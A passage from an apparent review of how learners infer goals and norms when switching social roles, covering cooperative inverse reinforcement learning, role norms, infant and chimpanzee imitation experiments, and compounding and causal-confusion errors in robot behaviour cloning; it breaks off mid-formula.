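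For example, suppose θ is either "coffee" or "tea" and the robot thinks them equally likely. Ann reaches for a small cup, which she would do 90% of the time if she wanted coffee and 30% of the time if she wanted tea. The odds are now three to one in favour of coffee, so the robot's belief in coffee rises to 75%. If the wrong drink lowers Ann's reward by 1 and a question lowers it by 0.1, guessing coffee lowers it by 0.25 on average, so the robot should ask. Because the robot shares Ann's reward, it has a reason to ask without being programmed to be curious, and Ann has the same reason to answer.

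The shared reward also makes the game easier to solve. Games in which several players hold private information are generally extremely hard to solve. In CIRL only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of situations times the number of possible θs, so a café with 50 situations and 10 possible preferences would have 500. The robot can act optimally by tracking only the current situation and its belief about θ.

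Real preferences are much more varied than that. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons, whereas its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for games that the two players repeat. These algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best achievable result, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

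### Why experts may not be the best teachers

IRL normally assumes that the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who wants the robot to do well should sometimes act differently. In their example, a human chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot chooses to make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1.

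Suppose θ is 0.49, so the expert slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. The robot would learn only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of both, worth 50 to her. That is 4.1 more than the 90 staples are worth, and she loses only 0.02 in her own turn.

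More generally, making one of each gives her 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples gives her 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips gives her 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The expert who ignores the robot chooses it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities. In this example it does, because if the robot could also make only two items, the human would do best to make two staples and let the robot copy her.

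However, the paper's experiment shows that different abilities aren't necessary. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid from the centre, and the robot then started from a random cell and moved on its own. The two had the same moves. In an example from the paper, the expert went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. A human who was teaching visited both areas of high reward. To choose such a path, the algorithm maximised

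φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) counts the features along path τ and φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The first term is the reward along the path, the second penalises a misleading path, and η sets the balance between them.

The researchers ran both kinds of demonstration for 500 random sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 features. With teaching, the robot lost less reward from not knowing θ, and its inferred preferences were closer to the true ones on two measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three results). Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly consistent but not perfect. If the robot expects perfection, many different preferences predict the same path, and the human has no way to signal which are hers.

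No people took part, and one reviewer complained that the paper had no experiment with real data. Another asked whether the expert did badly because it gave only one demonstration. That is plausible, since an expert who started from several places would have shown more of the grid.

Teaching also works better if the robot expects it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a human and a robot cooking together when only the human knew the recipe. In one example, she wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad, and she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to correct its mistakes reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and it helps her make soup. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants.

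With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

| How consistently the human chooses well | Standard IRL | Human teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly consistent (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The two players also need to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues note that if a human can press a red or blue button to request a red or blue object, "blue means red" works as well as "blue means blue", provided both players expect it. These strategies are also slow to compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the planning as still intractable while a robot is running, and looks for strategies that the robot can compute in time.

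CIRL addresses the coffee problem by making the learner a helper to one person. This suits a robot that fetches Ann's coffee, but it doesn't cover most role switches. A buyer and a seller want different prices, so they don't share a reward. If Ann wants to jump the queue, a robot that maximises her reward will help her do it, unless she cares about the people waiting.

### Following the norms of a role

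In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow normative standards that suit its social role, rather than anyone's preferences. A café robot would then make Ben's tea because someone behind a counter ought to do so.

They give several reasons to look beyond preferences. What people prefer in one context is a poor guide to what they prefer in another. Preferences also change, and people can adapt them to oppressive or addictive surroundings. CIRL has trouble with changing preferences because θ stays fixed throughout the game. If Ann's preferences change because the robot keeps bringing her coffee, the robot needs some standard besides her preferences to judge whether the change was acceptable.

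Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already train language models on role norms, even if they describe the training differently. Annotators who compare two replies usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would want as users. For general-purpose systems, the researchers propose the ideal of a good assistant, who stays uncertain about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects their values and may refuse to harm others. Such an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, so CIRL could supply part of what the role requires, while other norms limit what the assistant does for its user.

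Role switches also affect norms differently from goals. When a learner moves from serving at the counter to being a customer at a table, "bring people what they ordered" stops applying to it, and "wait your turn and pay" starts to. The learner has no old goal to carry over, but it needs to know the new role's norms.

People seem to have a way of learning roles. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue in *The Institutional Stance* that humans understand each other through two intuitive theories. One explains behaviour by what people believe and want, and the other, the institutional stance, explains it by interlocking roles with rule-like expectations. If roles interlock, people can learn something about the others by watching one, since a worker can't take orders unless customers place them.

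Reading experiments support part of this. Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger, in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, had 300 adults read short stories a few words at a time. In versions of one story, a café server takes the reader's empty plate, another customer takes it, or the server takes the reader's car keys. Across the stories, people read the ending about 390 milliseconds more slowly when someone acted out of role, and about 450 milliseconds more slowly when someone without the role did its job. In a later experiment by the same researchers, described by Silicon Canals, readers hardly slowed when one postal worker replaced another partway through an exchange, but they did slow when one customer replaced another. Readers apparently expected certain behaviour from "whoever holds this role", as in the third goal on the list. These experiments measure expectations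 about behaviour, though, not which goals people would adopt in the role.

Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, wrote the distinction between role and person into a reward function:

reward for a task = personal reward + role reward, if the task belongs to the role

Suppose steaming milk has a personal reward of −0.3 for a worker and a role reward of 0.8. At work the total is 0.5, the same as if she mildly enjoyed the task. Once she leaves the job, only the −0.3 remains, so she stops. A learner that had attributed the whole 0.5 to her tastes would expect her to steam milk at home.

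The researchers tested whether people reason this way by showing them a freelance worker's choices among four tasks, two of which paid. Fifty adults in each of two experiments judged how much the worker liked each task and cared about the job. In the first, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.87, but counting how often the worker chose each task did about as well, at 0.92. The second used cases where the two methods disagreed. In those, counting correlated with people's judgments at 0.95 and the model at 0.16. People did separate the worker from the role to some extent, since they tended to think the worker liked paid tasks less than unpaid ones chosen equally often. The researchers have not yet tested what people expect someone to do after leaving a role.

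### Unjust and disputed norms

A learner that picks up norms by watching will also pick up unjust ones. If the staff of a café serve well-dressed customers first, and everyone there accepts it, the learner may correctly infer that the role requires this and then do it more consistently than the staff did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They argue against relying on preferences because such norms can shape them, but the oppressiveness of these norms counts at least as strongly against copying them. Under CIRL, a robot working for a badly dressed customer would at least try to get that customer served.

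Complaints can help a learner tell a norm from a habit. Nobody minds if the worker stops tapping the milk jug, but customers object if she keeps their change. Complaints don't show whether a norm is fair, however, because people also object when someone breaks an unfair one. Davidson and Kelly argue in *Minding the Gap* that work on norms can take debates about injustice beyond a choice between blaming individuals and blaming social structures. If norms do connect individuals with social structures, a machine that follows norms faithfully could help keep an unjust arrangement going even though nobody involved wants that.

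A norm that is fair between people may also be wrong for a machine. Customers may owe a tired waiter some patience, for example, but it is hard to see why they would owe a robot the same. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI systems in social roles will inevitably learn the norms in records of human cooperation, and leaves open how far those norms should apply to AI.

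Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the target should be standards that the people affected have negotiated, or would accept on fair terms, rather than whatever norms happen to exist. A majority vote among annotators would not be enough, since most of them may be insensitive to some kinds of discrimination. Developers could instead choose annotators from the groups most at risk of harm or, when disagreement is serious, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

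This is a good answer to the charge of injustice, but it makes disagreement a bigger problem. A café's owner may want staff to urge customers to buy cake, while the customers want to be left alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and that disagreement does little harm when a system hardly affects outsiders. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system does affect outsiders, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

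They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they bargained, so that no actual negotiation is needed. But to predict such a bargain, a learner has to know what the owner, the staff and the customers each want and how much they would give up for it. It would still have to infer the preferences of several people, including some it has only seen from across the counter.

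## Experiments with children and other animals

Children copy other people long before they can explain what those people wanted, so psychologists infer what a child has learned from what the child does next. In a typical experiment, an adult does something with an object and hands it to the child, and researchers record whether the child repeats the adult's movements or tries to achieve the same result. In a smaller group of experiments, a child or an animal swaps roles with its partner.

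### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-old infants could infer an adult's goal from failed attempts to reach it. The study used five toys the infants had never seen. With a toy dumbbell, for example, the adult gripped both ends and pulled, but one hand slipped off. The adult did this three times, without naming the goal or looking frustrated, and then the infant had 20 seconds with the toy. An infant that copied the movements would let its hand slip, while one that had worked out the goal would pull the dumbbell apart, which it had never seen anyone do.

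Forty infants took part, ten in each of four groups.

| What the adult did first | Trials in which infants performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| Tried and failed | 80% |
| Succeeded | 76% |
| Handled the toys in other ways | 20% |
| Nothing | 24% |

The bottom row shows how often the toys alone prompt the act. The row above it is a control, and it shows that infants did not do more with toys simply because an adult had just handled them. Infants who had seen only failed attempts took about five seconds to perform the act, and those who had seen it succeed took about four. That difference could easily be chance, so the infants who saw only failures didn't seem to be discovering the act by trial and error.

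In a second experiment, 30 infants watched a person try and fail to pull the dumbbell apart, and 30 watched a machine whose pincers made the same movements and also slipped off. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 10% of the second did. Meltzoff concluded that infants interpret people, but not objects, in terms of goals. But the machine was a box with two mechanical arms, and the 2024 review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* reports that infants can identify a humanoid robot's goals from the age of six and a half months. Infants probably don't need to watch a real person to infer a goal.

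Infants can also be too young to complete a failed act. *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) reports that other researchers repeated Meltzoff's result at 18 and 15 months but not at 12. Schwier and colleagues think 12-month-olds may understand the goal but still fail because they have to imagine a result they have never seen.

In Meltzoff's group that saw the adult handle the toys in other ways, some of her acts had no effect, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Nine of the ten infants in this group copied at least one of these acts, compared with two of the 30 infants in the other groups. So infants of the same age ignored an adult's exact movements when she seemed to be trying to do something, and copied them when they could see no goal.

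### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

In an earlier experiment by Meltzoff, an adult leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 67% of 14-month-olds did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and concluded that she might have a reason for not using them.

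Twenty-seven infants watched an adult light a lamp with her forehead. In one condition she said she was cold and held a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. In the control condition she also wore the blanket, but her hands were visibly free. A week later, 75% of the infants who had seen her with free hands copied the forehead action, against 27% of those who had seen her hands occupied. (The better-known journal version from 2002 gives 69% and 21%.) Forgetting doesn't explain the low figure, because more than half of the infants who didn't copy the adult pointed playfully at her before lighting the lamp by hand.

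If the interpretation is right, infants make an inference that inverse reinforcement learning also relies on, which is that a choice reveals a preference only if the person had an alternative. The adult with the blanket had no alternative, so an infant with free hands had no reason to copy her odd method.

Every infant touched the lamp by hand at least once, and nine of the 12 who used their foreheads had already turned it on by hand. Wanting light therefore doesn't fully explain why they used their foreheads. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants were trying to find out what was special about the forehead, or reminding the adult of something funny she had done.

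#### Rival explanations

Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering from the original team, proposed in 2011 that infants copy what their own bodies can readily do. An infant needs to put its hands on the table for support when bending down to a lamp, and the adult's hands were on the table in the control condition. According to *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017), they added a condition in which the adult kept each hand on a ball on the table, so her hands were busy but in a position the infant could match. Infants copied her most often when her hands were on the table, whether free or on the balls. The 2017 study found that infants could imitate from memory, but found no sign that they were reasoning about the adult's choice.

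Another test by Paulus and colleagues is less convincing. Fewer infants copied the forehead action when the lamp stayed dark, which the researchers took as evidence against rational imitation because the adult's constraints had not changed. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012) replies that the adult's goal had changed. She was now apparently trying to touch the lamp rather than light it, and it is unclear what a rational infant should do then.

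An adult clutching a blanket may also distract infants, so that they pay less attention to what she does with her head. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) tested this by letting some infants get used to the blanket first and adding a distraction when the adult's hands were free.

| What infants saw | If infants reason about her choice | If distraction matters | Infants who copied |
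|---|---|---|---|
| Free hands | Many copy | Many copy | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding an unfamiliar blanket | Few copy | Few copy | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding a familiar blanket | Few copy | Many copy | 11 of 15 |
| Free hands, plus a distraction | Many copy | Few copy | 8 of 15 |

The result with the familiar blanket is the strongest evidence against the original interpretation, since the adult's hands were no freer than before. The difference in the bottom row is weak evidence, because groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance.

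In Schwier and colleagues' experiment, an adult made a toy dog jump into a house through the chimney, either because the door was locked or although it was open. The door was always open when the infants, 32 one-year-olds, took their turn. Of the 16 who had seen the open door, 13 used the chimney at least once, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen the locked one. Neither leaning on a table nor a strange blanket can explain this difference, so some form of reasoning about choices remains plausible. The evidence is still thin, because the two groups differed reliably only on the second of two trials. The original forehead result is easy to reproduce, but it no longer gives much support to the idea that infants work out why someone chose an action.

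### Copying useless steps

Older children also copy steps that have no effect on the result, which psychologists call overimitation. Horner and Whiten (2007) studied it with a tube containing a trap. Some observers saw a demonstrator use a tool to get a reward out. Others saw the demonstrator first lose the reward in the trap and then succeed. A control group saw the tool move above the tube without going in, to check whether drawing attention to the tool and tube was enough on its own.

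Anyone who understood what the demonstrator was trying to do could have learned from the mistake. Three- and four-year-olds did not learn from it, and tended to copy the demonstrator's actions whether or not those actions helped. Five- and six-year-olds could master the task, but the demonstrations seemed to make little difference. The chimpanzees did not benefit from seeing mistakes either, though two of the six developed a strategy that worked.

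In an earlier experiment, Horner and Whiten (2005) included useless steps in a demonstration with a puzzle box. When the box was transparent, so the steps visibly achieved nothing, chimpanzees mostly left them out, but three- and four-year-old children still copied them. This fits a wider pattern that Subiaul (2016) reports in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, that great apes are more likely to reach a demonstrated result in their own way than to copy the method.

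An ape that wants the food in a box only has to notice that the box opens. It doesn't need to infer that the demonstrator wanted the food too, so its success doesn't show that apes infer goals while children merely clone behaviour. Reproducing a result is good evidence of goal inference when the learner never saw the result, as in Meltzoff's experiment, but much weaker evidence when the result is food the learner already wants.

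Copying everything can also be sensible. Meltzoff and Williamson (2013) give the example of toddlers who hold a toy telephone to their ear and talk to people who aren't there. Children the same age in a culture without telephones might chew it instead. Children can't tell what a piece of plastic is for just by examining it, so if they waited to understand its purpose before copying, they would miss much of their culture.

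Faithful copying may itself be the child's goal. Meltzoff and Williamson (2010), in *The Importance of Imitation*, list several researchers who propose that infants imitate to engage socially with others. A child who wants to join in has a reason to copy the adult's step even if it does nothing to the box. That would explain why some infants lit the lamp by hand and then bent down to it anyway. It also makes overimitation hard to interpret, because a child who copies a useless step may think it works, think it is the proper way to do things, or want the adult to like them.

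### Taking the partner's place

In all of these experiments the learner takes over the demonstrator's role. To copy a partner after a role switch, a child has to change who does what to whom. In *The SocialAI school*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) give the example of a child who tickles an adult's arm after the adult tickles the child's. They have also run a role-reversal test on artificial agents. Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano (2005), in *Role reversal imitation and language in typically developing infants*, looked for role reversal in children aged 12 and 18 months. The adult sometimes acted on her own body and sometimes on the child's.

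Using both kinds of action helps because several simpler rules produce the right answer in one case and the wrong one in the other.

| Rule the child follows | Adult pats her own head | Adult tickles the child's arm |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the same body as the adult did | Pats the adult's head | Tickles its own arm |
| Always act on its own body | Pats its own head | Tickles its own arm |
| Always act on the other person's body | Pats the adult's head | Tickles the adult's arm |
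| Swap the two people | Pats its own head | Tickles the adult's arm |

Many 12-month-olds and many 18-month-olds reversed roles in each of the two ways. Games with objects were harder for the younger infants. Children with autism showed little role reversal of any kind. Within that group, and within the group of 18-month-olds, children who reversed roles more also had better language on various measures.

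These children had already watched the adult perform the action they then performed, so they could swap roles without understanding much about the activity as a whole. Rakoczy et al. (2014) warn against crediting toddlers with an adult understanding of roles. Children are much older before they coordinate complementary roles without an adult to keep the activity going.

#### Learning one role by playing the other

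Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, asked whether playing one role helps a player learn the other. They gave three- and five-year-old children and chimpanzees two tasks that required two players in different roles. Both species managed to collaborate on the tasks. The researchers then compared players who had no previous experience with players who had already played the complementary role with a different partner. Children did better in the new role if they had played the other one, but chimpanzees showed no reliable benefit.

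Fletcher and colleagues propose that young children combine both roles in a single "birds-eye-view" representation. A child with such a view sees the activity from outside, with its own role as one of the positions. It might remember that one person lifts the gate while the other pulls the tray, so to change places it only has to switch which person it is. This child is like the café learner from earlier, who understands every position at once, and is close to Mead's baseball player. An animal that remembers "when the gate opens, I pull" has to learn how to lift the gate almost from scratch.

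The children who had played the other role may have succeeded because they had learned how the apparatus worked, rather than what their partner did. The control condition does not rule out this simpler explanation. The chimpanzee result is also uncertain. The chimpanzees learned about 50% faster after a role reversal, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task may have been too complex for them to learn one role by playing the other, according to *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022).

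*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* (2025) describes a simpler test with a better control. A grape sat on one side of a see-saw, which had to be tipped before a chimpanzee could pull the grape in on a strip of paper. A human tipped the see-saw by hand for five chimpanzees, while a falling weight tipped it for five others as the human looked away. After 100 trials, both groups knew the equipment equally well, but only the first group had worked with a partner. The human then stopped helping, and the chimpanzees could reach the see-saw themselves.

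Three animals in each group got the grape at least once. Two animals from the group with a human partner tipped the see-saw by hand, six times each, while the other successful animals mostly used the paper as a lever. In the researchers' analysis, having a partner made a large difference to the method of success, but that analysis counts repeated successes by the same animals. If we count each animal once, two hand-tippers placed at random among the ten would both be in the partnered group about 22% of the time. The other group also never saw a hand tip the see-saw, so the two might have copied the movement without thinking of it as a partner's job. A third group that watched the human tip it for somebody else would help to separate copying from learning the partner's job.

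#### Changing places with a human

Povinelli and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for chimpanzees in 1992. A chimpanzee and a human shared an apparatus in which one player could see where the food was but couldn't get it, while the other could pull the handles but couldn't see which one to pull. Four chimpanzees each learned one role and then changed places with the human. Three of them did well in the new role almost immediately. The researchers compared this with how slowly the chimpanzees had learned their first role, since an animal starting again should have needed similar practice. Rhesus monkeys that learned a similar task showed no such transfer.

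The human partner may explain part of this success. A chimpanzee that sees food behind a barrier will probably reach towards it, and a cooperative human can treat the reach as a signal. These chimpanzees also had long experience with people, so some may already have known how to follow a pointing hand. Either way, they could succeed in the new role without having learned it from the old one.

Later experiments suggest that chimpanzees do understand something about a partner's role. The 2022 review describes one in which two chimpanzees needed different tools to get food, and the experimenters gave both tools to one of them. Most passed their partner the right tool. In another, pairs had to choose the same box out of several to be rewarded. Some pairs eventually settled on a box, but when the experimenters gave them new partners, they took just as long to agree again, because they had learned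 to choose a particular box. Children agreed faster with each new partner, presumably because they had learned that the goal was to match their partner's choice.

Monkeys' responses in a shared task can easily be mistaken for knowledge of a partner's role. In the joint Simon task, two players each respond to their own cue. If the partner's cue interferes with a player's responses, researchers infer that the player has the partner's task in mind. *The Joint Simon task is not joint for capuchin monkeys* (Martínez, Babb and colleagues, 2024) reports this interference in capuchins, but a closer analysis of the responses undermined the inference that they had their partner's task in mind.

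### Pronouns and signs

Pronoun reversal is a role-switch error that children make outside experiments. Speaker and listener are complementary roles, and "you" refers to whoever is listening. A young child who mostly hears "you" when being spoken to could reasonably conclude that the word is the child's own name. Both meanings fit everything that people say to the child, but they refer to different people when the child speaks. A child who has learned the wrong meaning says "you want juice" to ask for juice. The learner that watched only Ann had the same difficulty telling "Ann has coffee" from "whoever is the customer has coffee".

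A child who hears "you" only when addressed could take it for their own name, and more speech of that kind wouldn't correct the mistake. Overhearing other people would, because when a mother calls the father "you", the word can't be the child's name. Oshima-Takane tested this with 19-month-olds in *Children Learn from Speech Not Addressed to Them* (1988). Some heard pronouns only in speech addressed to them, while others also heard their parents use pronouns with each other. Only the children who overheard their parents later produced the pronouns without errors. They had seen somebody else in the listener's role, which is roughly what a second expert or a second environment provides in inverse reinforcement learning.

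Sign languages raise the problem even for a learner that only wants to copy the form of a sign. Shield and Meier (2018), in *Learning an Embodied Visual Language*, point out that a sign looks different to the signer and to the person watching. In the American Sign Language sign for "bathroom", the signer's palm faces outwards. A child who reproduces what it sees will turn its palm towards itself. A child who mirrors the signer will get that sign's palm right but move its hand the wrong way in the sign for "black", which travels sideways. To get every sign right, the child has to work out how the sign looks to the signer and check which hand the signer favours.

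Shield and Meier propose that all children begin by matching what they see and that most switch to mirroring during their second year, while people with autism may keep matching well into childhood or even adulthood. "Copy what she does" is therefore an incomplete instruction, and even a behavioural cloner needs a way to translate between the demonstrator's position and its own before it can copy the form of a role.

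### The disputed gap between humans and apes

Tomasello and others have built on such findings to argue that only humans form shared goals with a partner and see an activity from both sides. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, object that the evidence shows differences of degree. Apes vary a great deal, and those raised with extensive human contact are better at following a pointing hand. Apes also do better on tasks closer to their normal life. Sauciuc and Persson cite a study in which researchers compared how human and chimpanzee infants shared attention in three settings for each species. The ranges overlapped, and the researchers found no feature that only humans had.

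Sauciuc and Persson also object that researchers generalise about humanity from Western children. The objection applies to Meltzoff's two experiments, where 91 of the 100 infants were White and all came from one university's list of volunteers. The comparison with apes is also uneven, because a child in such an experiment often sits on a parent's lap and learns from an adult of its own species, whereas a captive chimpanzee often has to learn from a human.

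Upbringing probably doesn't fully explain why apes imitate less well than children. Subiaul reviewed apes that humans had raised or trained, which should be the best imitators, and found that they still had trouble copying new actions and gestures that weren't directed at an object. In one experiment, 30-month-old children copied even familiar actions almost twice as accurately as such apes. But this evidence is about imitation, and the more specific claim that only humans learn a role by playing its complement depends heavily on a chimpanzee result that leaned toward the opposite conclusion and on a task that may have been too hard.

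### What the learners wanted

In Meltzoff's experiment, an infant who pulls the dumbbell apart has probably worked out what the adult was trying to do. The infant may have adopted that goal, wanted to help her, or simply enjoyed having a turn. The action looks the same in each case because the goal of having the dumbbell apart doesn't involve any particular person. Food rewards make the motive even harder to identify, because an ape that cooperates to get a grape may see its partner as a collaborator or as a tool.

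Natural behaviour is no easier to interpret. In *Intentional Communication and Comprehension of the Partner's Role in Experimental Cooperative Tasks*, Hirata, Morimura and Fuwa (2010) discuss a chimpanzee, Loi, that seemed to be trying to get another chimpanzee, Masaki, to go somewhere with it. They suggest that Loi may only have wanted to make friends again.

Researchers can learn more by giving one partner a reason to stop cooperating. In one experiment from the 2022 review, two chimpanzees worked together for food, and one could get its share halfway through. It almost always took its food and left. Children in the same position kept working until their partner had a share too. Children also protest when a partner abandons a joint activity, and they excuse themselves or ask permission before leaving one. Bonobos return to a grooming partner after an interruption, but they may just like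 grooming. The children seem to recognise an obligation, although a child who stays to help might also be hoping for an adult's approval.

Even these experiments can't separate the purpose of a role from the aims of whoever holds it, because both players want the same kind of reward and both get it from the activity. A game in which one child guards a bowl of sweets and another tries to win them would come closer to separating the two. If the children then swapped roles, a former guard who had adopted the purpose of guarding as a personal goal would return any sweets they won to the bowl, while a former player who had learned only to want sweets would guard them poorly.

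## Experiments with small artificial agents and robots

Researchers can control everything an artificial learner sees and every reward it gets, which they can't do with a child or a chimpanzee. They can also put one trained agent into hundreds of unfamiliar situations and tally its behavior. A robot trained to copy people may fail when its situation differs from the demonstrations, while an agent trained on rewards may remain competent but pursue the wrong goal.

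### How small copying errors grow

A behavioural cloner trains on the situations its demonstrator encountered, but its own mistakes can lead it into different ones. Suppose a learner at the café copies the worker correctly 99.9% of the time. Sooner or later it will make a mistake, such as putting the milk jug down in the wrong place. The worker never did this, so the learner has no example of what to do next, and its next action may take it even further from anything it has seen.

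Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations the demonstrator visits, and let T be the number of steps in the task. A learner that recovered from every mistake at once would make about Tε mistakes. In the worst case it never recovers, so a mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

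ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, about 5 steps are spoiled on average instead of 0.1. The general bound is T²ε for a task of T steps, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the number of spoiled steps.

Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act for itself and then asks the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached. The learner adds her answers to its training data, trains again, and repeats the process. At the café, the worker would follow the learner around and tell it what to do about a jug on the wrong shelf. If the expert can recover quickly from such mistakes herself, the damage grows only in proportion to T.

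Foster, Block and Misra (2024) revise this picture in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They prove that cloning alone can achieve the same linear growth if the learner trains with the log-probability objective, its range of possible policies includes the expert's, and the expert follows one fixed policy without randomness. They also tested cloners on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards put on a common scale, the cloners did no worse at long tasks than at short ones.

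Robots often have to choose continuous quantities, such as how hard to push. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that imitation errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems and can't tell from the demonstrations which one it is. No smooth, deterministic policy can both imitate the expert closely and keep both systems steady. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The proof covers every method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy only from demonstrations, including methods that infer a reward first.

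Two common practices in robotics help. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a robot can avoid exponential growth in its errors by choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without looking in between, as long as the system is stable on its own. If it isn't, the expert can demonstrate while random noise disturbs her actions, so that the data include small mishaps and her recoveries from them. By the same reasoning, a learner would gain more from watching the café worker on a day when people keep bumping into her than on a smooth day.

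### Copying an effect instead of a cause

An agent that learns by copying can also rely on the wrong part of what it sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the network learns to brake when the light is on. Once the network drives by itself, it doesn't brake, because the light stays off until it does. With the dashboard covered, the same network would have to learn from the pedestrians in the road.

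To test this, de Haan and his co-authors gave some cloners the action taken one step earlier, which should have made their tasks easier. In three Atari games it appeared as a small symbol on the screen, and in two simpler control tasks it was an extra input. The cloners with this information either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never matched them. In Pong, the cloner with the extra information predicted the expert's moves in new demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played.

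The same thing happened to networks that learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some received the car's recent positions as input and others did not.

| Measure | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting new demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

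The number of collisions varied widely, but the network given less information did better on all three driving measures. The other network was better at predicting what a human driver would do, so choosing between them by prediction accuracy would have meant picking the worse driver.

One can test whether the light causes braking by switching it on and watching the driver. De Haan and colleagues automated this test. They trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then had it try different subsets and kept those that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol for the previous action. Another version, which asked an expert what to do instead of using trial and error, did not work on the Atari games.

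Researchers have since found the problem in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that see their past observations and learn to repeat their last action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of the human demonstrator's gaze to steer the learner towards what mattered to the human.

#### Large robot models

More data has not solved the problem. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three robot models trained on a collection of over a million demonstrations. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data but came from different laboratories' recordings, and the models apparently responded to how the scene looked and ignored the instruction. In a test with a real robot, the researchers trained a model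 on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second task from viewpoint A, the model did the first task.

They measure how closely viewpoint and task go together on a scale from 0, when neither reveals anything about the other, to 1, when each completely reveals the other. For two sets of recordings that have no viewpoints or tasks in common, the value is

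4 / (C + 4)

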